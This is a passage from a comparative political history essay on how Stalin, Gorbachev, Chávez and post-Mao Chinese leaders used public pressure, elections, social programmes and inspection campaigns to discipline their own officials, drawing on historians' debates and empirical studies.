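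Dozens more trials followed in the autumn, after Stalin told regional leaders in August to organise them in their districts. Fitzpatrick's *How the mice buried the cat* describes one at Aleshki, in the Voronezh region, where the defendants included a village boss named Kochetov and his superior, the chairman of the district soviet. The typical defendant was a poorly educated party member from a peasant family. The indictment called his crimes counter-revolutionary, but most were acts that peasants resented, such as expelling a family from the collective farm, and peasants testified against him in court.

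These grievances were real, and peasants' letters to the authorities were full of the same complaints, so the state did not need a trial to learn about them. It chose when to air them in public and what crime to charge, and Stalin could take credit for punishing an official the village hated.

Manning concluded that the purge may have restored some confidence in the government, and that ordinary people in Belyi slept more soundly in 1937 than communists did. At farm meetings about "wrecking", the officials were the ones afraid to attend. But Manning was writing before the Soviet archives opened, and these later showed that the largest police operation of these years, which began in August 1937, mainly targeted former kulaks. In a single autumn month, a village could watch its boss go on trial and lose a dozen of its own people to the police.

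### Did pressure from below drive the terror?

Between October 1936 and November 1938 the police arrested about 1.7 million people, and courts and special panels sentenced 740,000 of them to death. Historians agree that Stalin's government did this, but disagree about how far other people pushed it to do so.

The American historian J. Arch Getty, who has written about the elections since *State and Society under Stalin* (1991), thinks that much of the pressure for mass arrests came from regional secretaries. According to Khlevniuk's summary of his argument, Stalin intended to use contested elections to the soviets against secretaries who had grown too powerful. In this account, the secretaries feared defeat because former kulaks had just regained the vote, so they pressed Stalin to drop the contest and approve mass arrests of the people who might have opposed them.

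Wendy Goldman's *Terror and Democracy in the Age of Stalin* (2007) studies factories and trade unions. It argues that repression went along with a campaign for democracy, in which party leaders urged workers to criticise and remove corrupt or negligent officials. The leaders started the process, but as accusations emptied one post after another, the result was "a chaotic war of each against all".

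Khlevniuk rejects both accounts. Against Getty, he points out that after long searches nobody has found evidence that Stalin planned a real contest. He adds that Getty does not explain how mass arrests would have protected the secretaries. This objection is weaker, because a secretary who feared the votes of former kulaks had an obvious interest in seeing them arrested. His third point is much stronger. By July 1937 the police had been removing first secretaries for months, and the survivors were so desperate to please Stalin that they could hardly dictate terms to him.

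The documents also indicate that the initiative came from Moscow. Getty relies on a Politburo decision of 28 June 1937 that approved executions in Western Siberia, supposedly at the urging of the local secretary, Robert Eikhe. But on 2 June the deputy of Nikolai Yezhov, head of the NKVD (the political police), had told the regional police chief that Yezhov attached great importance to finding a conspiracy there. The police chief then fabricated one. A month after the Siberian decision, the Politburo approved Order No. 00447, which gave each region quotas for arrests and executions. The first plan called for about 270,000 people to be arrested, 76,000 of whom were to be shot. Regions could ask for higher quotas, but Moscow had to approve them.

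Khlevniuk challenges Goldman on how many arrests began with a denunciation. Researchers found denunciations in fewer than 0.5 percent of the cases they studied in the Tomsk police archive. The police worked mostly from their own card files and from names that prisoners gave under torture. When Yezhov asked regional police chiefs late in 1937 for examples of conspiracies that workers or farmers had helped to expose, the chief in Omsk answered that there had been none.

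Khlevniuk is right about who launched the terror and set its scale. His article is a polemic, though, and the Tomsk figure bears on a narrower question than Goldman's. If a worker denounced a factory director at a union meeting, the police files might hold no record of it, but the director could still lose his job and his friends. Goldman's work suggests that such pressure needed encouragement from above. In *The Mass Dissemination of Terror*, Goldman (2008) found that factory party committees carried on much as usual for some time after the murder of the Leningrad leader Sergei Kirov in 1934, apart from occasional references to Trotskyists and wreckers. Accusations from below probably affected which local officials fell and how frightened the others were, but they did not determine how many people died.

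In November 1938 Stalin ended the mass operations by order and soon replaced Yezhov. The arrests should have been much harder to stop if fear among party secretaries or anger among workers had been driving them.

### Gorbachev opens the press and weakens the Secretariat

Gorbachev became party leader in 1985 and set out to reform the economy and government, a programme he called perestroika. He began, as was usual, by replacing officials. By March 1989 about two-thirds of regional party leaders were new, but he told colleagues that the way officials treated the public was changing only slowly. The new leaders had the same job as their predecessors, in which pleasing Moscow mattered more than pleasing anyone in the region.

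Glasnost, or openness, was Gorbachev's first way around the party apparatus. From about 1986 the leadership let newspapers, magazines and television discuss shortages, corruption and Stalin's crimes, so citizens could read things about officials that the officials would have kept out of any report. Editors soon went further than the leadership wanted. Party secretaries complained that even *Pravda*, the party's own newspaper, was attacking them. Mao had also used the party press against the party, but by 1988 many Soviet editors, unlike Mao's, did not wait for the leader's signal.

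In the summer of 1988 Gorbachev called a party conference, the first since 1941, and used it to win approval for a new national legislature with contested elections. The conference also backed a plan for the party's local first secretaries to chair the local soviets, but only if they won a vote. A first secretary whom the public rejected would be in an embarrassing position, without Gorbachev having to dismiss him.

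That autumn Gorbachev reorganised the Central Committee's Secretariat, which supervised the party's daily work, checked that regions carried out orders, and handled senior appointments. Stalin had used it to build his own power in the 1920s. Gorbachev abolished most of the departments that oversaw the economy, set up six policy commissions, and moved his conservative deputy, Yegor Ligachev, from ideology to agriculture. The Secretariat then largely stopped meeting. Gorbachev had good reason to fear the Secretariat, since party colleagues had removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after he reorganised the regional committees. But he also relied on it to get regional first secretaries, such as those in Siberia, to do what he wanted.

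### The elections of March 1989

The new legislature, the Congress of People's Deputies, had 2,250 seats. Ueno (1990) sets out the election rules in *Electoral Reform and the 1st Congress of People's Deputies of the USSR*.

| Type of seat | Number | Who chose the deputies |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial districts of roughly equal population | 750 | Voters |
| National territories, with 32 seats for each of the 15 republics and fewer for smaller units | 750 | Voters |
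| Public organisations, including 100 seats each for the Communist Party, the trade unions and the co-operatives | 750 | Congresses or governing committees of each organisation |

Ueno suspects that the third group of seats existed partly to protect leaders and intellectuals in Moscow, who had no local following and might have lost in ordinary districts. Gorbachev took one of the party's hundred seats. Most regional secretaries had to run in ordinary districts.

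Workplaces could nominate candidates, and so could a meeting of more than 500 local voters if a majority agreed. Officials found ways to interfere. One factory manager packed a selection meeting with his own workers and kept out a rival's supporters. The law allowed but did not require more than one candidate per district, and 399 of the 1,500 districts had only one. Of 191 first and second secretaries who ran, only 65 faced a competitor.

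Candidates who ran unopposed could still lose, because voters could cross out a name and a winner needed more than half of the votes cast. Yuri Solovyov, the party chief of Leningrad and a junior member of the Politburo, ran unopposed and got 110,000 votes, while 130,000 people crossed him out, according to Savranskaya (2019). In the Russian republic, 25 of 77 regional first secretaries lost. Counts for the whole country come to about thirty. Ueno's list names 29 regional first secretaries, and the Politburo was told that a total of thirty regional and city secretaries had lost.

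Voters turned against officials more than against party members. Party members and candidate members took 87 percent of the seats, up from 71 percent in the previous legislature. The share held by full-time staff of the party, the trade unions and the youth league fell from 17.9 to 10.5 percent.

Two days later the Politburo met to discuss the results. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1989) records that about 90 percent of voters in Moscow had chosen Boris Yeltsin, whom Gorbachev had removed as the city's party chief in 1987. Yeltsin had won 74 percent among officials of the legislature and the Council of Ministers, who voted where they lived, and 80 percent at the graduate school of the political police, by then called the KGB. No internal report would have told the leaders that their own staff supported him. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov,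 said they finally had a realistic picture of the country.

Soviet leaders disagreed about how to respond to the party officials' election defeats. Ligachev blamed the press and wanted some newspapers brought under control. Anatoly Lukyanov, a close colleague of Gorbachev's, reported that party workers felt the Central Committee had abandoned them to demagogues. Gorbachev was unsympathetic, and said that party workers drew salaries and asked for protection when they ought to join in and act. But he also said that defeat alone was no reason to dismiss anyone. Most of the losers therefore stayed in charge of regions that had just voted against them, with less reason than before to help Gorbachev.

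### From the Congress to the end of the Soviet Union

The Congress opened on 25 May. Television carried the debates live, and millions watched deputies criticise the leadership to its face. One of these deputies was the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had let return from internal exile less than three years earlier. Yeltsin and other reformist deputies formed their own group.

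In the republics, local officials began to look for support outside Moscow. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Soviet Party Officials Defeated* reported that in Latvia, candidates from a new national movement, the Popular Front, or endorsed by it had won 25 of 29 seats. In Estonia, a similar movement beat several local party leaders, but the republic's top three communists each got over 90 percent of the vote because the movement backed them. These results showed officials that they might survive by siding with their own voters against Moscow.

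Gorbachev kept moving power from the party to elected bodies. In March 1990 the Congress removed the party's guaranteed leading role from the constitution and elected him president of the Soviet Union, without a popular vote. The republics held their own elections that spring, and Russia's new parliament chose Yeltsin as its chairman and declared that Russian law took precedence over Soviet law. In June 1991 Yeltsin won a popular election for president of Russia with 57 percent of the vote.

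Two months later the head of the KGB, the defence minister and other senior officials detained Gorbachev at his holiday house and announced they were taking over. Yeltsin called on Russians to resist, some army units refused to act, and the attempt collapsed in three days. Yeltsin suspended the party in Russia, and Gorbachev resigned as its leader. In December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the union. The Sakharov Foundation's *37th Anniversary* notes that the 1989 vote was the union's last national election.

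### Why Stalin could stop and Gorbachev could not

Stalin never let anyone else gain from his appeals. A worker correspondent could bring down a foreman but had no office or organisation of his own. The secret ballots of spring 1937 stayed inside the party, and Stalin cancelled contested elections to the soviets before anyone could win a seat by opposing an official. Throughout, the NKVD answered to him and not to the regional secretaries, and it could remove the officials whom the public attacked or arrest members of the public. Stalin could also replace officials with the many young party members who had trained as engineers and managers since 1928. Mao had fewer replacements and needed the army to end his campaign, and he then had to worry about it.

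Gorbachev commanded a large police force and army too. Soldiers killed demonstrators in Georgia in April 1989 and in Lithuania in January 1991, and each time he drew back from wider repression. This was partly a moral choice. He had told the Politburo that he did not want unity based on fear, and wider repression would have destroyed what he was trying to build. Force also may not have worked well by then, given how students at the KGB's own school had voted.

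Gorbachev's reluctance to shoot was only part of his difficulty. The party apparatus that was obstructing him also held the country together, because the republics had wide formal powers and only party discipline made them obey Moscow. Weakening the Secretariat loosened that discipline before the new Congress and presidency had regional staff to replace it.

Other causes also contributed. Politburo members blamed the 1989 election results on shortages of goods such as sugar and laundry detergent, and on pensioners' falling living standards. Oil prices were low, and the Baltic republics had wanted independence since Stalin annexed them in 1940. A leader who kept the apparatus strong would have faced these problems too. But in 1988 the party was the only legal authority an angry Latvian or Muscovite could turn to, and by 1990 there were elected leaders who could claim to speak for them.

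One of the four things a ruler can seek from such an appeal is a popular mandate. Gorbachev never sought one for himself, although he did more than anyone else in the country to create free elections. He might well have won a national vote in 1989 or early 1990, when he was still popular. When he and Yeltsin came into open conflict, Yeltsin could point to the votes of millions of Russians, while Gorbachev had been made president by a Congress in which a third of the seats were not filled by popular vote.

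## Chávez's missions and communal councils in Venezuela

Unlike Gorbachev, Hugo Chávez had won a national election. Venezuelans elected the former army officer president in December 1998 with 56 percent of the vote, after twenty years of economic decline and growing disgust with the established parties. He inherited ministries that those parties had staffed for four decades, and a state oil company, PDVSA, that was used to running its own affairs. Chávez mostly built new organisations alongside the ministries, rather than setting crowds on his officials as Mao had. He staffed these organisations with volunteers, Cuban doctors and political supporters, and paid for them largely with oil money.

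### Missions outside the ministries

The new social programmes, called missions, came out of a crisis. In April 2002 senior officers removed Chávez from power for two days. In December the opposition began a national strike, which managers at the state oil company PDVSA joined, and the economy stood still for two months. Chávez outlasted the strike, dismissed thousands of PDVSA employees and took control of the company. But according to *Antipoverty Programmes in Venezuela* (Daguerre 2011), his support in the lowest income group had fallen from 94 percent to about 34 percent. His opponents were also collecting signatures for a vote to recall him, so he needed to help poor voters quickly.

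Barrio Adentro, one of the first missions, put Cuban doctors in the slums. Mercal sold subsidised food, Robinson taught adults to read, and Identidad issued the identity cards people needed to vote. By 2008 there were about thirty missions.

Daguerre calls the method "institutional bypassing". Chávez created each mission by decree, with its own budget and a foundation to run it that answered to the presidency, not to a ministry. Volunteers taught classes or did social work for very little pay, while managers owed their posts to their political affiliation and could lose them at any moment. Chávez could bring in some of his staff from Cuba, whereas Mao had run short of people to replace the officials he overthrew.

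Before Chávez, Carlos Andrés Pérez, who became president in 1989, had also set up foundations to get around slow ministries, which the World Bank was recommending at the time. Foundation and ministry officials then fought over territory. Chávez used the same method with much more money.

Much of that money never passed through the ordinary budget. *An Empty Research Agenda* (Weisbrot, 2008) reports that the oil company PDVSA spent $13.3 billion on social projects in 2006. That was 7.3 percent of GDP, on top of the 13.6 percent that the central government spent, so about a third of reported social spending went through PDVSA. Mark Weisbrot, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, was defending Chávez's record, but he acknowledged that no complete breakdown of PDVSA's spending was available. The Venezuelan economist Francisco Rodríguez objected in *How Not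 to Defend the Revolution* that Weisbrot's figures included large infrastructure projects, debt refinancing and military spending.

### The communal councils

The communal councils were more involved in daily life than most missions. A law of April 2006 let groups of 200 to 400 neighbouring families form a council and apply for public money. ZNetwork's *Innovative Policies, Social Inclusion and Institutional Weakness* reports that a ministry sent organisers to tell residents that about $60,000 was available for local projects, but only through a council. By early 2007 about 20,000 councils existed.

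Unpaid spokespeople handled a communal council's daily business, and an assembly open to all residents chose the projects. The law put the councils under a presidential commission, but in practice they dealt mainly with inspectors and a ministry, called the Ministry of the Communes from 2009. The inspectors photographed the work halfway through, before the state released the next payment.

Each council also had a commission of residents to monitor spending. This was a sensible answer to the delegation problem, because neighbours, unlike an auditor in Caracas, can see whether a wall has been built. But the commissions had no formal link to the national audit office, and the government was reluctant to prosecute wrongdoers in poor communities. If a resident did accuse a spokesperson of misspending, the council got no new money during the long court case, so the whole street could lose its repairs.

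### Aló Presidente

Chávez also dealt with the public in person. From May 1999 to January 2012 he hosted *Aló Presidente* ("Hello, President") on state television and radio. The show started at eleven on Sunday mornings, had no script and usually ran well into the afternoon. People asked him for jobs, houses or medical treatment, and he could order a minister on air to deal with the case.

Chávez also used his television programme, *Aló Presidente*, to discipline officials. In April 2002 he dismissed seven PDVSA executives by name on air, blowing a referee's whistle. *Frontline on Aló Presidente* (Quico, 2008), a post on an opposition blog, praises an American documentary for its account of how Chávez "brutalizes his own ministers and supporters" on the show. Quico was not a neutral observer, but the rebukes were broadcast publicly. They were an easy way to frighten officials, since each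 one reached all of them at once, but they gave ministers little reason to bring Chávez bad news.

As a source of information from the public, the programme was limited to the requests it could handle in an afternoon. *Broadcasting Populist Leadership* (2014), a study of the transcripts, treats it mainly as a way to promote Chávez's image and strengthen his emotional bond with the public.

### Two hundred people to answer Twitter

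Chávez opened a Twitter account on 27 April 2010, partly to counter opponents who were using the site to organise protests and ridicule him. Within about ten days he had received nearly 54,000 messages and announced a team of 200 aides to manage them, according to *Chavez rockets to No. 1 on Twitter in Venezuela* (2010). Stabroek News' *Chavez hires hundreds to help him reply on Twitter* (2010) reported that he said half came from supporters who approved of his policies, while the others asked for help or complained about services. By 19 July he claimed to have received nearly 288,000 requests for help, in a speech covered by AZERTAC's *Chavez claims to receive nearly 288,000 help requests through Twitter*.

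If 288,000 requests arrived over 83 days, about 3,500 came in each day. One person spending a minute on each would need 58 hours to read a single day's requests. If 200 aides worked five days a week, each would have to handle about 24 requests per working day, which leaves roughly 20 minutes per request in an eight-hour day. In that time the aide had to read the message, find out who sent it, check whether it was true, work out which office was responsible, and reply. Aides would need more time for messages of support and abuse.

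The team could not build a house or repair a power line, so requests for such help still went to the ministries. CIOL quotes Chávez describing how he would lie awake, start replying and phone his ministers: "Help me here. Locate this person." AI now does much of the reading and sorting of messages to the presidents of Russia and the United States, but people still have to act on the requests.

"Now I am aware of many things going on here", Chávez said of his Twitter account, in a report by The Hindu, which noted that the account was known as a way around the bureaucracy. Billy Vaisberg, who ran a directory of Venezuelan Twitter users, told CIOL that supporters saw Chávez as the man who solved problems and blamed the people around him when things went wrong. But once they believed their messages reached him directly, he would find it harder to blame anyone else.

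### How many people learned to read?

The missions were supposed to produce results that the ministries had not, and outsiders tested this most thoroughly for the literacy programme, Misión Robinson. On 28 October 2005 Chávez declared Venezuela free of illiteracy. A deputy foreign minister later said that UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, had officially declared it so. A UNESCO official denied this, in a statement quoted by Katy (2006), in *Could the government be lying about illiteracy?*

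In *Freed from Illiteracy?*, Ortega, Rodríguez and Miguel (2006) checked the government's literacy claim against its own household survey. *Sharing the Oil Wealth?* (Rodríguez, 2007) gives the main numbers.

| | People |
|---|---|
| Taught to read and write, according to the government | 1,482,543 |
| Illiterate people over 15 in the survey, first half of 2003 | 1,107,793 |
| Illiterate people over 15 in the survey, second half of 2005 | 1,015,725 |
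| Fall between the two surveys | 92,068 |
| Most favourable estimate of the mission's own effect | 51,136 |

The government said it had taught more people than the survey had found to be illiterate before the mission, and most of those people were still illiterate afterwards. Some of the fall in illiteracy would have happened without the mission, because literacy had been rising for decades. Ortega and colleagues therefore compared each age group with its own trend since 1975, and compared changes between states. They found at most a small positive effect, and in many versions of the test could not distinguish it from zero. Ortega and Rodríguez (2008) reached the same conclusion in the published article.

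Rodríguez suspects that the official total came from the reports of trainers and supervisors, who wanted to show success. He adds that teaching so many people would have required 1 to 2 percent of the labour force to work as trainers, and he found no sign of them in the budget. If he is right about the reports, the mission had the same weakness as the communes that announced miraculous harvests in 1958. Chávez had bypassed the education ministry, but he still relied on people to report on their own work.

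Rosnick and Weisbrot (2008) replied that the survey was too crude to measure the programme and that the statistical tests were unsuitable. Weisbrot explains that interviewers asked whoever was at home whether each family member could read and write. If a woman said yes for a brother who could only sign his name, and he later learned to read a newspaper, the survey would record no change. Weisbrot reports that other reasonable versions of the tests found a significant effect, but Rodríguez answered that those estimates showed the opposite.

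The objection about the survey is good, and Misión Robinson may have helped many people who could barely read. But the objection does not show that illiteracy had ended, since relatives were still describing about a million people as unable to read. Weisbrot himself conceded that the government may well have exaggerated. Chávez and everyone else would have learned much more from testing students before and after the course, as Weisbrot suggested.

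### The price of a signature

The constitution that Chávez introduced in 1999 let voters force a recall vote on an elected official halfway through a term if 20 percent of them signed a petition. His opponents' first two petitions against him failed, but nearly 3.5 million people signed a third in late 2003. Chávez won the resulting vote in August 2004 with 59 percent.

Signing was public. A pro-government legislator put the signers' names on his website, and Chávez warned on television that anyone who signed against him would be "registered for history". Officials then received a computer program called Maisanta, which covered 12.4 million voters. By typing in a voter's identity card number, a user could see whether the voter had signed the third petition and whether they took part in several of the government's social programmes.

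In *The Price of Political Opposition* (2009), Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues used this database to find out what happened to the signers. They matched voters to people in the national household survey by birth date, sex and small local district, and compared signers with non-signers among the 145,937 people matched, from 1997 to 2006. The gap between the two groups hardly changed until 2004. In 2005–06 signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent relative to non-signers', and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points (revised to 1.3 in the version published in 2011). Signers became less likely to work for the state and more likely to have informal jobs.

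Non-signers in similar occupations and industries suffered no similar loss, which suggests that the signers' losses did not come from something else that hurt the kind of people who sign petitions. The most convincing evidence comes from the third petition, the only one that Maisanta recorded. People who had signed it lost about 9 percent, while those who had signed only the earlier two had no measurable loss. Third-petition signers had already lost about 3 percent in 2003–04, so some of the damage may have begun when their names were online but before the program spread.

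Hsieh and colleagues could not directly observe employers using the list to fire people. But in their 2008 survey of 1,248 people, 24 percent of those who had changed jobs because of a layoff attributed it to their political opinions. They also estimate that moving people into jobs that suited them less cost the economy about 3 percent of GDP. That estimate is much less certain because it assumes that workers and employers share the gains from a good match equally.

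Like the Chinese critics of 1957, these Venezuelans had used an opening the ruler himself had provided, and they were punished for it afterwards. In Venezuela, however, an official needed only an identity card number to find them.

### Help for the poor or rewards for supporters

The strongest argument for the missions is that they gave more people access to doctors and food. Weisbrot counts 1,628 primary care doctors in the public sector in 1998 and 19,571 by early 2007, and says about 40 percent of the population could get subsidised food. Rodríguez, a critic, also counted more than 15,000 Cuban doctors in poor neighbourhoods, but he disputes how much difference they made. Infant mortality fell from 21.4 deaths per 1,000 births in 1998 to 15.5 in 2005, but it had been falling for decades, and Rodríguez notes that hospitals were short of supplies. Even so, families that had never had a doctor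 nearby now had one, and the opposition promised to keep the main missions if it won power.

Critics accused the government of giving this help to its supporters. Caracas Chronicles' *Cepalismo for the 21st Century* (2006), another opposition blog post, claimed that officials chose beneficiaries after checking that they had not backed the recall, and that nobody published evaluations. Maisanta's record of who used which programme would have made such checks easy, but it does not prove that officials carried them out everywhere.

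*Clientelism and Social Funds* (2007) examined how some missions distributed resources around the country and found that the government used them both to win political support and to get oil money to the very poor. Either aim gave the government a reason to send money to poor districts with many wavering voters. In 2004 Chávez campaigned on the slogan "Don't let them take your missions", which would not have worked if the missions had given people nothing.

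### A second bureaucracy

The new bodies gradually acquired the paperwork they had been set up to avoid. The government had financed worker cooperatives generously, but only about 48,000 of the 140,000 registered in 2006 were functioning by 2007. From then on, cooperatives had to get a certificate from a ministry every three months, with accounts signed by an accountant. Under a 2009 law, three spokespeople from a communal council had to sign each request for money, and a state body had to approve it before a bank would pay. An adviser to the legislature called the procedure "time-consuming and at times complicated, but 100 percent necessary", according to the ZNetwork article.

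Vuelvan Caras, a mission that trained unemployed people to form cooperatives, had a similar history. It began under four government departments that failed to coordinate, so Chávez moved it to a single ministry. Officials admitted to Daguerre that most people had enrolled for the monthly allowance. Chávez relaunched the mission under the name Che Guevara, and when Daguerre visited in 2008, almost everyone interviewed there had been appointed very recently. Two years later the mission's head said that even the Cubans had criticised the lack of continuity.

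Chávez created a second bureaucracy, but not a very good one. It was large and expensive, and its staff reported on their own success, but it lacked the experienced people and settled rules that make a ministry useful. Its political appointees had strong reasons to be loyal but little time to learn the job. Chávez also kept the old ministries, so Venezuela had to pay for both.

Oil had made this affordable. Between 2012 and 2020 income per person fell by 73.8 percent, and *Social Policy in Venezuela's Bolivarian Revolution* (2026) describes how broad social programmes turned into handouts of cash and goods that the government increasingly distributed for political reasons. After Chávez's party lost the legislative election of December 2015, his successor, Nicolás Maduro, put party members and their allies in charge of new local committees that delivered subsidised food. *How Clientelism Works*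 (2023) studies how elections affected such deliveries in the state of Barinas, where the authorities unexpectedly repeated the election for governor in 2022. Voters there became more likely to receive food packages than a comparison group that had no repeat election.

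## Campaigns in China since 1978

Many of the officials who took over after Mao's death had been targets of his last campaign. They kept using campaigns, which could still get a very large bureaucracy to focus on one thing at the same time, but they no longer invited the public to overthrow officials.

### Campaigns under other names

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping declared the era of campaigns over and gave the instruction to "rely on the masses, but do not launch campaigns", as the political scientist Elizabeth Perry recounts in *From Mass Campaigns to Managed Campaigns*. In a 1982 speech Deng promised that there would be no "movement" against embezzlement and bribery, but demanded prompt and stern punishment for both. In a July 1983 talk he repeated that the party would launch no more political movements, but also asked every large city to organise several campaigns against crime and to mobilise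 the public for them. The first "Strike Hard" campaign began the next month. Its targets included "counterrevolutionaries", according to the human rights organisation Dui Hua, so a campaign against crime could still be used against political opponents.

Other leaders under Deng had the same difficulty with the word "campaign". At a meeting on inflation in September 1988, someone proposed running a campaign without announcing it as one. Premier Li Peng wrote in his diary that the room went tense, but he volunteered to take charge. His plan encouraged the public to report price rises and sent inspectors to follow up the reports.

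Perry calls such drives managed campaigns. Officials run them, set their limits in advance and no longer use the language of class struggle. Party members still go to the villages, hold meetings and pick local activists, but Perry finds that grassroots officials have replaced ordinary peasants as the "main objects and actors". This means that the officials who carry out a campaign are often the ones whose behaviour it is supposed to change.

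Some villagers missed the older mass campaigns. In 1997 a party journal reported a "cry" for them, and in 1999 the political scientists Kevin O'Brien and Li Lianjiang found that many villagers wanted agents from higher levels to come and remove corrupt local officials. What these villagers wanted was closer to the work teams of 1963–65 than to the Red Guards.

### Work teams after Mao

Those villagers partly got their wish, because the party never gave up work teams. The teams enforced birth limits in the 1980s and 1990s, and under Xi Jinping, the leader since 2012, they have worked to reduce corruption and rural poverty. Perry (2021) reports in *Missionaries of the Party* that by the end of 2018 the party had appointed nearly 500,000 "first secretaries" to lead teams in villages. Their average age was 37, and about half had advanced degrees. These village teams stay for several years, unlike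 inspection teams, which arrive suddenly and move on.

Perry argues that work teams give central leaders information that the bureaucracy has not filtered, and remind villagers that the leadership cares about them. Local officials complain that the teams are unpredictable and expect too much. The teams also need supervision, and some local governments use cameras and facial recognition to catch members who slip home to see their families.

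It is unclear how much the teams have reduced poverty, and Perry cites a study predicting that the villages will fall back into poverty once the teams leave. Perry thinks the larger effect may be on the team members, many of them young academics, who tend to come home more committed to the party. That would make the teams valuable to the leadership even if they did little for the villages, but it is a different benefit from controlling local officials.

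### How the environmental inspections work

The central environmental inspections are the best-documented attempt to discipline local officials with a managed campaign. The environment ministry already had a good deal of information before they began. From 2013 it had automatic monitors installed at about 30,000 large plants, which produced more than three-quarters of China's industrial emissions. Provincial websites published the readings every hour.

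Shen, Wang and Zhang explain why this was not enough in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (2023). The ministry could see which factories broke the standards, but it relied on city environmental bureaus to punish the factories and report the punishments. City governments funded the bureaus and wanted the factories to keep producing. Many bureaus were also short of money and received a share of the pollution fees and fines, so they gained when a factory kept polluting.

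In July 2015, after several episodes of severe smog in Beijing, the leadership announced that central teams would inspect every province. A pilot began in Hebei in early 2016, and by September 2017 teams had visited all 31 provincial-level regions.

About a month before each inspection, the central government chose a team, mostly from the ministry and the party's General Office. The team spent roughly a month in the province, where it took complaints from residents, visited cities and counties in secret, and made surprise checks on factories and the bureaus that regulated them. Firms that it caught usually had to pay a fine and either shut down or treat their pollution. The team then reported its findings to the provincial government. The results had to appear on official websites and in the news, and the province had to write and carry out a plan to fix the problems.

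The sauce company Laoganma is an example of the local protection the teams faced. It was a large taxpayer in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, and its neighbours had complained for years about greasy fumes. To attract the factory, a local government had agreed to pay for its pollution control and signed a contract limiting what the environmental bureau could do there. When the central team reached Guizhou in April 2017, it received 19 complaints about the fumes in three days. The team summoned the company four times that year. In May the city government met for several hours about the fumes, and in November the provincial environment department set a deadline. The company reportedly solved the problem by adopting new technology and moving its factory.

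According to official figures, the first round of inspections drew about 135,000 complaints. Teams punished about 29,000 firms, had 1,527 people detained and held 18,199 officials to account. Fines totaled 1.43 billion yuan, an average of about 49,000 yuan (less than $8,000) per firm, so a large factory had much more to fear from closure than from the fine.

Complaints averaged roughly 145 a day in each province during a team's visit, few enough for the team to read itself. Chávez's figures for his Twitter account imply about 3,500 requests a day. The Chinese inspectors kept the number down by asking about one subject, in one province, for one month.

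### Did powerful firms start to obey?

Shen and colleagues examined whether the inspections weakened the firms that local officials had been protecting. They measured a firm's bargaining power by its share of its city's industrial output, on the reasonable assumption that officials go easy on a factory the local economy depends on. They used 16,870 annual records of firms in six polluting industries between 2014 and 2018, most of them from confidential ministry files. For each firm they counted how often its average daily emissions of dust, sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides exceeded the legal limit, which happened 109 times a year on average.

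They then compared firms in the same province and year, allowing for differences between industries, types of owner and cities. They also held the firm's own output constant, because a big factory has more chimneys and therefore more chances to break a limit. This leaves the effect of a firm's local importance, since a factory of a given size matters more to a small industrial town than to a large city.

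The calculation transforms violations using ln(*x* + √(*x*² + 1)), which behaves much like a logarithm but also works for firms with no violations. The main results are as follows.

| | 2014–16 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on the firm's share of city output | 0.066 | 0.002 |
| Standard error | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Annual records used | 9,998 | 6,648 |

Shen and colleagues describe the earlier effect as an increase of about 0.07 percent, but on this scale a coefficient of 0.066 would normally mean about 7 percent more violations for each extra percentage point in a firm's share of city output. Those shares had a standard deviation of 2.35 points, and a firm whose share was larger by that amount would have had about 17 percent more violations. In 2017–18 the gap had practically disappeared. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.03, which rules out a gap as large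 as the earlier one.

Before the inspections, the more important firms were also punished less for each violation. The 2023 working paper finds that they received about the same punishments as other firms despite breaking more standards. In the journal version, which has the same title, Shen, Wang and Zhang (2025) write that these firms faced "fewer penalties", which may mean fewer for each violation. Either finding counts against the idea that rich firms simply broke the rules and paid the fines. Protection by local officials is a better explanation. It also fits the finding that the early gap was concentrated in cities where a few firms dominated and in cities whose party secretary was in his first two years, when earlier research suggests that secretaries enforce policy less strictly.

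The effect reportedly lasted after the teams left. When the first round ended, the government announced that inspections would continue, and a second round ran from 2019 to 2022. Firms and officials in 2018 therefore knew that a team would come back, but not when. In Zhou's terms, the leadership had turned a campaign into nearly a routine. In an interview in the Current Digest of the Chinese Press (2026), a researcher on China's anti-corruption work says such uncertainty is itself a source of power but can make enforcement arbitrary and weaken trust in formal institutions.

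The evidence for this is weaker than for the gap in 2014–16. Inspection teams visited every province within two years, so there is no uninspected group for comparison, and the leadership was giving pollution more attention throughout the period. In 2014 the coefficient was 0.111, well above the average for 2014–16, so the gap may have started to close before most of the teams arrived. Only one full year in the data, 2018, falls between the two rounds. Some firms may also have switched off their monitors when emissions rose, and the researchers discarded the highest 1 percent of readings as likely errors, which could have removed some of the worst violations.

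The study also compares the behaviour of important firms with that of others, so the gap between them could have closed without the air getting any cleaner. Perry cites research by Valerie Karplus and Mengying Wu that found repeated waves of inspections did not bring sustained reductions in air pollution. The findings can both be true, since the inspections may have ended a privilege for favoured factories while doing much less about pollution as a whole.

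Even so, this is better evidence of lasting discipline than exists for any of Mao's campaigns. One likely reason for the discipline is that inspectors could tell who had obeyed. In the model of punishment from the opening section, officials obey when disobedience raises their chance of being punished. Inspectors with chimney readings could target the factories that broke the limits and the bureaus that had let them, whereas Mao's party secretaries in 1957 had no comparable way to measure disloyalty.

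### Rebuilding villages in Ganzhou

Managed campaigns have gone worse where the goal was harder to measure and officials had more to gain from the work itself. In October 2005 the party announced that it would build a "New Socialist Countryside", with better roads, schools, clinics and housing. Over the next year or so, all of China's county party secretaries and magistrates, more than 5,300 people, had to attend week-long training sessions. The city of Xuzhou alone sent 3,078 work teams to its villages.

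Ganzhou, a poor prefecture in southern Jiangxi province, became a model for the drive. Jiangxi had set up village construction councils led by retired officials, elderly schoolteachers, model workers and party members who held no post. The councils gave residents a say through people they knew. Ruijin, a city within Ganzhou, recognised 18 types of model village, which suggests some flexibility. But the political scientist Kristen Looney, who studied Ganzhou, found that the policy lost its early emphasis on participation and moderate change as it turned into a top-down campaign to demolish and rebuild villages.

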